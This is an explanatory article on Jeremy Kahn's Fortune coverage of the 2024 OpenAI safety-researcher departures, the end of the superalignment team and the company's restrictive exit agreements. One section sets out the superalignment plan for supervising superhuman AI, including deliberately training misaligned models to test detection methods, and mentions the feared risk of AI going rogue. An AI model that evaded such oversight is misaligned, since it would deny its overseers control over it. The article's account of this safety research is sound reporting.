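# Jeremy Kahn's coverage of the 2024 departures of safety researchers from OpenAI

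## Who Jeremy Kahn is and what had happened at OpenAI before May 2024

Jeremy Kahn is the AI editor of *Fortune*, the American business magazine. In 2024 he reported and commented on a series of departures from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. The best known of those who left were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They had led the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control future AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both men resigned. Kahn wrote about the resignations and the contracts that discouraged former employees from criticising the company. He also asked how far OpenAI's safety promises should be trusted.

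Kahn's background is in business and technology reporting. According to his *Fortune* biography, he joined the magazine in New York in 1997, later became managing editor of the *New Republic*, reported from New Delhi, and spent eight years at Bloomberg before returning to *Fortune* in 2019. He lives in London. His book, *Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future*, came out in July 2024, two months after the resignations.

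Much of Kahn's commentary appears in Eye on AI, *Fortune*'s AI newsletter. He is its lead author, but others also write it, so an essay there is not necessarily his. *Fortune*'s Brainstorm A.I. index lists fifteen newsletters from 1 August to 19 September 2024, of which Kahn wrote five, Sage Lazzaro eight and Sharon Goldman two.

### The articles

Four pieces from 2024 carry Kahn's name and deal with the departures. They differ in kind and in the evidence behind them.

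- **17 May, news report, with Sharon Goldman.** Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, covered Leike's resignation. They worked from public posts on the social network X, and credited Bloomberg with the news that the team was being dissolved.
- **21 May, exclusive, Kahn alone.** For this article Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on about six anonymous people who knew the superalignment team's work. It is the most substantial piece of original reporting he did alone on the subject.
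- **21 May, newsletter, Kahn alone.** Later the same day came an Eye on AI essay, in which Kahn (2024), in *Microsoft must again contend with OpenAI drama*, gave his own opinion of the events. Goldman compiled the news and research items beneath it.
- **1 October, investigation, with Goldman and Kali Hays.** Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, interviewed current and former employees, all anonymous, about strains inside the company, and returned briefly to the May resignations. With three bylines, no sentence in it belongs to Kahn alone.

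Kahn's colleagues wrote other *Fortune* reports on the same events. Hetzner (2024) wrote *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, published on 15 May, and Goldman wrote the 23 May report on the company's bad fortnight (Fortune, 2024). A colleague also wrote the 26 August article that named further safety researchers who had left and included an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo (Fortune, 2024).

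Kahn's other work from the second half of 2024 is only loosely related to the departures. On 2 July he wrote a newsletter about a former OpenAI researcher who expected human-level AI within the decade, and about Bill Gates's disagreement. On 17 December, in an article listed in Fortune's *OpenAI* archive, he argued that the top AI labs were not doing enough to make AI safe. When another safety expert left OpenAI in October, David Meyer covered the departure.

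### AGI and the company built to reach it

OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a single AI system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. Kahn's definition varies slightly. In November 2023, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) defined AGI as AI at least as smart as people at most cognitive tasks. In his May 2024 exclusive, Kahn described a system "as smart as any person", which is a higher bar, taken literally. By October, Kahn and colleagues were writing of typical human abilities. These differences don't affect his argument.

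Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Kahn attributed their motive entirely to fear of a monopoly. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind for $600 million the year before, and would own AGI if DeepMind reached it first. Musk has since given safety as a reason too. *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) cites his recollection of growing alarmed that Google's cofounder Larry Page did not care about AI safety. Both motives matter because critics of OpenAI in 2024 judged the company by its founders' original purposes.

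Donations fell far short of what OpenAI needed. Musk pledged $1 billion, then quarrelled with the other founders and left, and the nonprofit received $130.5 million in all. So in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Kahn reported that Microsoft held a minority stake in a limited liability company, and a holding company owned the majority. The nonprofit, the employees and the other investors owned the holding company, which the nonprofit controlled through another limited liability company.

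The nonprofit's board could hire and fire the chief executive, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a seat on it. Investors' profits were capped at 100 times what they had put in for the earliest investors and less for later ones, and everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Kahn wrote that all six board seats had to go to people with no financial interest in the business. The rule OpenAI published when it set up the partnership was looser. It allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes, but those directors could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

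Because of this structure, OpenAI gave employees rights to a share of future profits instead of ordinary shares or stock options. Employees could sell these rights to outside investors when the company arranged a sale. At the time of Kahn's article, investors were negotiating a sale that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, enough to make many employees extremely wealthy. The rights are relevant to the later dispute over exit agreements, and Kahn simply calls them equity in his 2024 pieces.

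Kahn thought the arrangement was unsound. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million, according to documents *Fortune* had seen, and it trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion since 2019 but, according to Semafor, had handed over only a fraction of it. Kahn argued that, whatever the formal terms, Microsoft had a large say in what the board could do because it could cut off OpenAI's money and computers. He wrote that the structure had been "basically a time bomb" since the first Microsoft deal. He acknowledged that he did not know how fast OpenAI was spending money, on which his argument depends quite heavily, or whether the company was already profitable.

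The structure he described no longer exists. According to OpenAI's *Our structure* page, the company announced on 28 October 2025 that the for-profit had become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation must by law weigh its stated mission alongside its owners' interests.

### The superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike, then head of alignment, were to lead the team together and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In a footnote they said they had chosen the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" "to stress a much higher capability level". They wrote that such systems seemed far off but could arrive within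 the decade.

In the exclusive, Kahn described superintelligence and its dangers in stronger terms than OpenAI had. He wrote of a hypothetical system "smarter than all humans combined", while OpenAI had described one only as much smarter than humans. He also paraphrased OpenAI as warning that a superintelligence might seek "to kill or enslave people". Sutskever and Leike had written that its power could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The feared outcomes are similar, but OpenAI's version mentions the risk of an AI "going rogue" without saying that it would aim to kill or enslave people.

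Developers at the time steered their models largely by having people judge the answers and training the models towards the ones people preferred. This method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They would often be unable to do so with a system much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI conceded that its existing methods would not scale to such systems.

The plan was to get help from AI itself. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher, a system roughly as good at this research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on aligning more capable systems. To trust the automated researcher, the team needed several things:

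- a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging;
- an understanding of how a model behaves on tasks that nobody has supervised;
- automated searches for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings;
- a test of the whole procedure, in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check that their methods caught the worst of them.

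OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and called the goal "incredibly ambitious". To succeed, it would have to produce a solution with evidence and arguments that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort, and Kahn later examined that pledge in his exclusive. Leike explained the plan in public that July, including in a long interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

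OpenAI announced the Superalignment team as an addition to its existing work on making current products such as ChatGPT safer and limiting their misuse. Closing the team would therefore remove the group the company had called its "chief basic research bet" on the long-term problem, but it would not by itself mean that OpenAI had stopped testing its models.

### The firing of November 2023

Four months after the announcement, on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. In the statement that Fortune (2023) quoted, the board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this hindered its work, but it gave no example. Kahn and colleagues misquote the phrase as "not been completely candid" in their October 2024 investigation. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed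 Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned as the company's president within hours.

Sutskever was one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, and the board chose him to tell Altman, as Kahn reported the following May. His reasons for the vote are less certain. The day after the firing, Mollman relayed a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI products and how to reduce the harm they might do. In May 2024, Goldman and Kahn wrote that safety had clearly been a point of contention on the board, but they cited no source. The board had mentioned candour but not safety. Safety was plausibly part of the quarrel, but the evidence here rests on anonymous sources.

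Kahn's own contribution that weekend was Sunday's article about Microsoft, in which he predicted that if Altman returned, he would probably have Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to thank. Kahn also pointed to the employees, whose chance to sell their stakes would suffer if investors withdrew. That evening Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to start a new AI team. On Monday Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted taking part in the dismissal. He then signed an open letter with Murati and most of the staff, who, as Fortune (2023) reported, told the board to resign and reinstate Altman or face a mass defection to Microsoft.

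Altman returned within five days of his firing. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted against him, left the board. Sutskever also lost his board seat but kept his job, and Fortune (2023) described him as "severely chastened". Adam D'Angelo was the only director to stay. According to Fortune (2023), former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined D'Angelo on an initial board tasked with appointing a larger one. Altman later regained a board seat.

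Kahn had written on the Sunday that if the board asked Altman back and resigned, it would prove that the structure had failed. That is very nearly what happened. The nonprofit had used the one power that set OpenAI apart from an ordinary company, but could not enforce its decision. The staff threatened to leave, and they had somewhere to go because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The staff's role makes it harder to say that Microsoft alone defeated the nonprofit, as Kahn's article might lead one to expect.

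The new board hired a law firm to investigate the affair. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, the firm concluded that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, but that nothing he had done required his removal. Employees began calling the episode "the Blip".

### From the firing to May 2024

The superalignment team continued its work and in December 2023 published a paper on experiments in which, as Kahn put it, a less powerful AI model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for the human supervisor in this small-scale version of the team's central problem. Sutskever had not returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement, and people who knew the team's work said he had no part in directing the team by then.

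Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had broken the company's founding agreement and charter. In *The legal premise of Elon Musk's OpenAI lawsuit is weak*, an Eye on AI essay of 5 March 2024, Kahn (2024) gave the suit little chance of succeeding in court but took the questions behind it seriously. More than two months before the superalignment team's leaders resigned, he was already asking whether OpenAI had stayed true to its founding purpose.

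On 13 May 2024 Murati presented a new model, GPT-4o, in a live webcast that OpenAI had timed for the day before Google's annual developer conference. Sutskever was still an OpenAI employee, at least formally.

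## The resignations of Sutskever and Leike and the end of the superalignment team

### Two farewells

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after the GPT-4o webcast, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, its research director, would replace him as chief scientist. Altman told staff that the departure was very sad and called Sutskever "a dear friend". *Fortune* ran a Bloomberg wire story that evening, and Kahn had no part in breaking the news. *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported the change and recalled Sutskever's role in Altman's firing the previous November.

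Sutskever's post on X was warm. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) reproduces it in full, along with the week's other statements. Sutskever called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was "confident" that the AGI OpenAI built under the leadership of Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki would be "both safe and beneficial". He said he was going to work on a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him and would give details later.

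Leike announced his own resignation within hours, writing only "I resigned." The next morning Hetzner covered both departures for *Fortune* and read Sutskever's post as a sign that he was not leaving over safety.

Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on Friday 17 May. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. But he had disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities for quite some time", and they had finally reached "a breaking point". He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to people who try to trick it), alignment, confidentiality and the effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind"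 for months and was sometimes short of computing power. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years.

Goldman and Kahn reported these posts the same day and quoted Sutskever's "confident" line alongside them. They included the "shiny products" remark and Leike's closing appeal to OpenAI's employees, but left out his complaint about computing power and his list. Much of the list concerns models OpenAI would release fairly soon, so Leike was complaining about the neglect of everyday safety work as well as of his own team's long-term research.

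### When Leike resigned

*Fortune* gave three different days for Leike's resignation. Hetzner wrote that Leike posted "I resigned" on Tuesday. In his newsletter of 21 May, Kahn wrote that Leike resigned on Thursday and published his criticisms a day later. In the exclusive, published the same morning, Kahn wrote that Leike "announced his own resignation Friday, two days after Sutskever's departure".

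Leike's posts settle most of this. He announced his resignation on Tuesday night. His Friday posts, which explained why he left, began "Yesterday was my last day", so his last day was Thursday 16 May, as CNN (2024) also reported. The newsletter is therefore right if "resigned" means that he stopped working there, and the exclusive is wrong. *Fortune* itself had published Hetzner's report of the announcement on its site on Wednesday morning, and Friday was three days after Sutskever's news. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates the two-word post to Wednesday 15 May. The time difference probably explains this, since a post from late on Tuesday evening in California would carry Wednesday's date in New York.

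This small slip changes the story a little. Leike quit within hours of Sutskever and kept his reasons to himself until the day after he had left, but anyone who read only the exclusive would think that he waited until Friday, then resigned and denounced the company at once. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) cites an anonymous person as saying that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for Leike after a series of disagreements with the company, which fits the short gap between the two resignations.

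### The end of the team

News that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team also came out that Friday, and again other outlets reported it before Kahn. His *Fortune* story with Goldman, which credited Bloomberg, appeared just after noon in New York. Popular Science credited the technology magazine *Wired* "and other outlets". Gizmodo (2024) also relied on *Wired*, and according to Quartz, OpenAI had confirmed the decision directly to *Wired*. It is hard to tell whether Bloomberg or *Wired* published first. Bloomberg Law's copy of the Bloomberg story, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), is timestamped three hours after the *Fortune* story, so it is presumably an updated version.

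OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its wider research. John Schulman, another cofounder, would be scientific lead for alignment work, though by late August Fortune listed him among those who had left. A separate preparedness team, which OpenAI had set up the previous October to study catastrophic risks from its models, continued. OpenAI therefore still had people working on alignment under a designated lead, but no longer had a separate group whose leaders could argue for that work alone.

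People disagreed about how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) pointed out that Google and Meta had also dispersed the members of safety teams. The companies argued that safety work is more effective when spread across a firm than when isolated in one team. Their critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for the work and a say in decisions. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the more favourable view seriously. Leike had led a dedicated team and still struggled to get computing power, so having one did not guarantee resources. But it is difficult to see why the same researchers would have more success asking from inside other departments, without a leader of their own.

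The following Tuesday, Kahn published original reporting that the team had about 25 people left and that, after Leike's resignation, OpenAI told them it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Mowshowitz, drawing on an earlier interview with Leike, put the team at about 20 people six months before. If both figures are roughly right, the team had not been shrinking, despite its difficulties with computing power.

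Kahn's account of the order of events differs from OpenAI's. He wrote that the leaders left and OpenAI then closed the team, but the company told Axios that the integration had begun "weeks ago". If that is true, OpenAI was already breaking up the team while Leike was running it, and the reorganisation may have helped drive him out. There is reason to doubt the company's version, because OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the decision look planned, and Leike did not mention any merger in his posts, although it would have supported his complaint. Kahn did not mention this version. He had asked OpenAI for comment and received no reply.

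He also reported that OpenAI had lost at least six other AI safety researchers, from different teams, in recent months. He named only Daniel Kokotajlo, who had told Vox that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". The others may have included William Saunders, Ryan Lowe, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who appear on Mowshowitz's list with Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo. The list sets aside Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law.

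Kahn's wording, that OpenAI had "lost" the researchers, is accurate, but they left for quite different reasons, and not all of them in protest. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April, reportedly for leaking information. Saunders would not say why he had left, and Lowe said only that he had some projects under way. Of these people, only Kokotajlo had publicly attributed his departure to distrust of the company.

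### Where Sutskever had been since November

Sutskever had barely appeared in public since the November firing, and "What did Ilya see?" had become a running joke among people who follow AI. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had no longer been leading the superalignment team and that he had not even had access to its work since Thanksgiving. Kahn noted that this contradicted reports that Sutskever was co-leading the team remotely, but did not say whose reports they were.

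In a comment on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that logged the week's events, one reader wrote that Sutskever had not been back to the office "but has been working remotely", citing a Vox article. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg's reporters that Sutskever had stopped working from the San Francisco office, but they had no source for the claim that he was working remotely.

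These accounts are partly compatible, since Sutskever could have done some work for OpenAI from home without having anything to do with the team. People who knew the team's work were well placed to say who was leading it, so Kahn's evidence on that point is better than a forum comment, but they were less likely to know how Sutskever spent the rest of his time. Kahn went further than the evidence he gave when he wrote, without attributing the claim to a source, that Sutskever "never returned to work at OpenAI". Another commenter on the forum pointed out that OpenAI's credits for GPT-4o listed Sutskever under "additional leadership", although that could easily reflect work he did before November.

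If Kahn's sources were right, Leike had been running the team alone for six months. That would mean Sutskever had stopped leading it in practice before he announced his departure, and that Leike's resignation left the team with nobody in charge. It would also make sense of Leike's remark that the trouble had grown "over the past few months", roughly the time he had been without his co-leader.

### The reply from Altman and Brockman

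Altman first replied to Leike on Friday, 17 May, with a short, conciliatory post. "He's right we have a lot more to do", he wrote, and promised a longer post. The longer post appeared on Brockman's account the next morning, signed "Sam and Greg".

They thanked Leike and defended the company's record. They wrote that OpenAI had made the world more aware of the risks and opportunities of AGI and had laid the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely, citing GPT-4 as an example. They also cited the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for matching its safety work to the stakes of each new model. They expected people to use systems made up of several models and tools, which would act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. Making these systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", and they were willing to delay releases for it. They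 called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", along with strong security. They wrote that there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI, and they thought "empirical understanding" could help.

Kahn summarised this approach twice on 21 May. In the exclusive, he wrote that it would put much greater emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future, more powerful models safe. In the newsletter that afternoon, he put it more strongly, writing that OpenAI saw rigorous testing of current systems as the best way to work on safety, "rather than theoretical research" into future ones.

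The text gives the milder version some support. Most of its concrete measures concern models that OpenAI had released or was building. Altman and Brockman did not mention the superalignment team, superintelligence or Leike's complaint about computing power, and they did not explain who would now do the team's work. The text appeared a day after news of the team's closure, so it was reasonable for a reporter to notice those omissions.

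Altman and Brockman never contrasted testing with theory, so the newsletter's version goes too far. They wrote that OpenAI would "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales", and they named scalable oversight among the problems still to solve. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. It was close to the centre of the superalignment team's plan, and in his farewell posts Leike had listed early work on it among his team's achievements.

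"Theoretical" is also an odd word for the team's work. Its December 2023 paper reported experiments on real models, as did much of its other published work. It would have been more accurate to contrast research on the models OpenAI was about to release with research on much more capable models that did not yet exist. Even that contrast does not quite fit Leike's complaint, since he thought the company was neglecting both.

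Other readers found little in the statement. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called it "lengthy but ultimately vague", and Mowshowitz thought it contained nothing new. They were mostly right. The post commits OpenAI to so little that it is weak evidence of any change of strategy. The closure of the team is much better evidence, and Kahn could have based his point on that.

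### Why each man left

Leike said publicly that he left because he disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and thought OpenAI was not on course to solve the safety problems ahead of it. Five of Kahn's sources supported what Leike wrote about computing power, which was part of the pledge that Kahn's exclusive revealed OpenAI had not fulfilled. Leike did not say which decision finally led him to resign, and he did not criticise Altman or anyone else by name. One anonymous source told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the immediate trigger, but that source was describing another person's motives.

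In May 2024, the only reason Sutskever gave for leaving was his new project. Popular Science wrote that he had left "allegedly over similar concerns" to Leike's, but did not say who alleged it. Kahn was more careful, noting that Sutskever had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman and had been absent since, without claiming that Sutskever had resigned over safety.

Sutskever has since explained his departure. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reports that in a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said, "Ultimately, I had a big new vision", which had seemed to him more suitable for a new company. He founded that company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024 to do what he called "a new and different kind of research". Its name suggests that safety was part of the attraction, but wanting to pursue safety in a new way does not mean he left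 because OpenAI had neglected it.

Sutskever testified at the trial on 11 May 2026 that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. In his view, the way Altman behaved made it harder to achieve anything ambitious, such as building AGI safely. He still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had little to gain financially from damaging the company's case. He also said he had backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Fortune (2026) reported.

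This seems inconsistent with his farewell in May 2024, when he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI with Altman in charge. He may have changed his mind about Altman in the six months after the firing, or he may have been polite. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time gave anyone leaving with a stake in the company a strong reason to be polite, though it is unknown whether this influenced Sutskever. The farewell is therefore poor evidence that he had no worries about safety. But his complaints in court were about Altman's conduct up to November 2023, and when a lawyer asked him directly why he had left, he talked about his new idea.

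## The exit agreements that kept former employees silent

In the days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, outsiders guessed at the reasons because, as Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox put it, "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking". On 17 May 2024, Piper revealed that former employees were silent because OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a contract that forbade them to criticise it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report.

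### How the terms worked

Kahn described the terms in his exclusive four days later. The exit agreement contained a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI had told employees that anyone who refused to sign would forfeit their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also claw back equity from former employees who had signed if they criticised the company in public, or even acknowledged that the clause existed.

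Piper had seen the agreement. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, she wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life, a detail Kahn left out. He also wrote that OpenAI had "forced" people to sign, which is slightly too strong, because Kokotajlo refused even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI with $200,000 in savings and vested equity worth $2 million on paper. If she refuses to sign the exit agreement, she can say what she likes but, according to the company, loses the equity. She signs. A year later, a reporter asks her whether OpenAI tests its models properly. She thinks it doesn't, but saying so would put her equity at risk, and so would revealing that she signed an agreement that stops her from answering. She can praise the company or decline to comment. If she declines, the reporter can't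 tell whether she has no complaints or is afraid of losing her equity.

Companies often pay departing staff extra for a promise to stay silent, but OpenAI offered only to let its departing staff keep the vested equity they already had. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back that equity was "egregious and unusual".

Piper published a second report on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which showed how OpenAI had pressed people to sign. In two cases they had only seven days to do so, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee got legal advice and declined, the company changed its threat and told him he would be unable to take part in future share sales. That could have left him with equity he had no way to turn into cash.

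Kahn wrote only about the equity, but signing may have carried a further risk. According to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, people who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. If that reading of the contract is right, a critic who had signed could have owed OpenAI more than the equity was worth.

### Why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous

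Vox reported the agreements before Kahn did. In his newsletter of 21 May, he called the nondisparagement clauses "draconian" and credited Vox with reporting that researchers who had recently left shared Leike's concerns but were afraid to speak on the record. The exclusive, published that morning, described the terms without giving a source and did not credit Vox with reporting them until it discussed Altman's reply.

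Kahn added an example of how the agreements affected reporting. He wrote that the people who told him about the superalignment team's computing power had asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Some of them were presumably current employees, since they had jobs to lose, though Kahn did not say how many.

The main finding of Kahn's exclusive rests on about six anonymous sources, whose credibility readers cannot judge. But the exit agreements gave those sources a specific financial reason to withhold their names, which makes it less likely that they were avoiding responsibility for a weak story. The agreements also make it unwise to read much into the silence of other former employees. Few people publicly backed Leike's criticisms at first, but we can infer little from that about how many agreed with him.

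### Altman's reply and the documents

Altman responded on X to Piper's first report on Saturday 18 May. Kahn relayed the response three days later without saying whether he believed it. By his account, Altman said he had been unaware of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Altman also said the company was changing its exit paperwork and that any former employee worried about an agreement could contact him directly.

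In the newsletter, Kahn described a ban on criticism backed by a clawback, then wrote that OpenAI was removing "the clause", without making clear which he meant. Altman apologized for the clawback, a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He did not say that OpenAI would drop the ban on criticism.

The documents in Piper's second report, published the next day, made Altman's ignorance harder to believe. They carried the signatures of several senior executives:

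- Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled employees' equity, dated 10 April 2023. They gave the company wide powers to cancel vested equity or stop former employees from selling it.
- Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested equity.
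- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement itself.

Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, wrote that OpenAI's executives "seem to have feigned ignorance". Altman's signature does not quite prove this, because chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read closely. It does make him responsible for the terms, and he had accepted some responsibility in his post, writing that he should have known.

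The company as a whole has a weaker excuse. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. That spring, an OpenAI representative was still warning a departing employee by email that not signing "could impact your equity". Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. That Wednesday, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap also took employees' questions about the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

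Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov made the accusation in a declaration filed in April 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then he had joined Anthropic, a competitor.

Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity has held up better. The leaked documents contain threats to do so, but Piper did not report a case of the company carrying one out. Still, the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it. Kokotajlo believed he had given up his equity by refusing to sign, and someone less willing to lose it would have signed.

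On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) also reported that the company was removing the nondisparagement language from its standard exit papers and releasing most former employees from it. This went well beyond Altman's post of five days earlier, and he offered it only after Vox published the documents.

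OpenAI kept the clause in force only where it was "mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Such terms are more likely when someone has negotiated their own departure, so this exception may have covered some of the most senior people to leave. OpenAI did not say how many people it covered. Transformer noted that it was also unclear whether former employees who had refused to sign could take part in share sales. The company told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

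Kahn seems to have written little more about the agreements themselves. According to a colleague's summary in Fortune the next day, his 28 May newsletter discussed what Altman's lack of integrity and the board's failure to oversee him meant for AI regulation. Sage Lazzaro returned to the nondisparagement agreements in Fortune's 30 May newsletter.

### Confidentiality after May 2024

Kahn and colleagues returned to the subject briefly in their October 2024 investigation, writing that all their sources had asked for anonymity "for fear of violating nondisclosure clauses in employment or exit agreements". OpenAI had released most former employees from their nondisparagement clauses more than four months earlier, so this could look like a broken promise.

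Nondisclosure and nondisparagement are different obligations. A nondisclosure clause forbids someone to reveal confidential information, even if it makes the company look good. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and relies only on public information. For example, a former employee who calls OpenAI's published safety policy feeble breaks only a nondisparagement clause, while one who reveals that an unreleased model did well in a secret safety test breaks only a nondisclosure clause.

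Bloomberg pointed out that nondisclosure clauses are standard at many technology companies. OpenAI never offered to drop them. Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement but was still bound by a nondisclosure clause. He could say that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders but could not freely describe everything he had seen.

In May Kahn's sources had feared losing their equity, but in October the reporters mentioned only confidentiality. The change in policy may have removed the earlier fear, though this is only a guess, because the two articles had different subjects and probably different sources. Confidentiality was still a serious restriction for a reporter, since the most useful thing an insider can offer is usually something the public doesn't know.

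A group of insiders had already raised this problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. According to VentureBeat, eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," they wrote, in a line quoted by Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They also complained about confidentiality agreements, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

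The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- They would give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would allow open criticism as long as employees protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

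OpenAI had largely conceded the first of these in May. The last would have weakened its nondisclosure clauses, a much bigger request to make of a company with valuable secrets. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed the letter, credited the company with changing its nondisparagement policy but warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

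In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive government whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. This complaint differed from the one about public criticism because companies generally may not use contracts to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC.

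The law has since moved closer to the letter's proposals. A California act signed in September 2025 protects certain safety staff at AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers reports to the authorities or within the company, but not to the press or outside safety groups.

### The dismissals of October 2026

That limit became important when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October 2026, and Kahn's colleagues covered it for *Fortune*.

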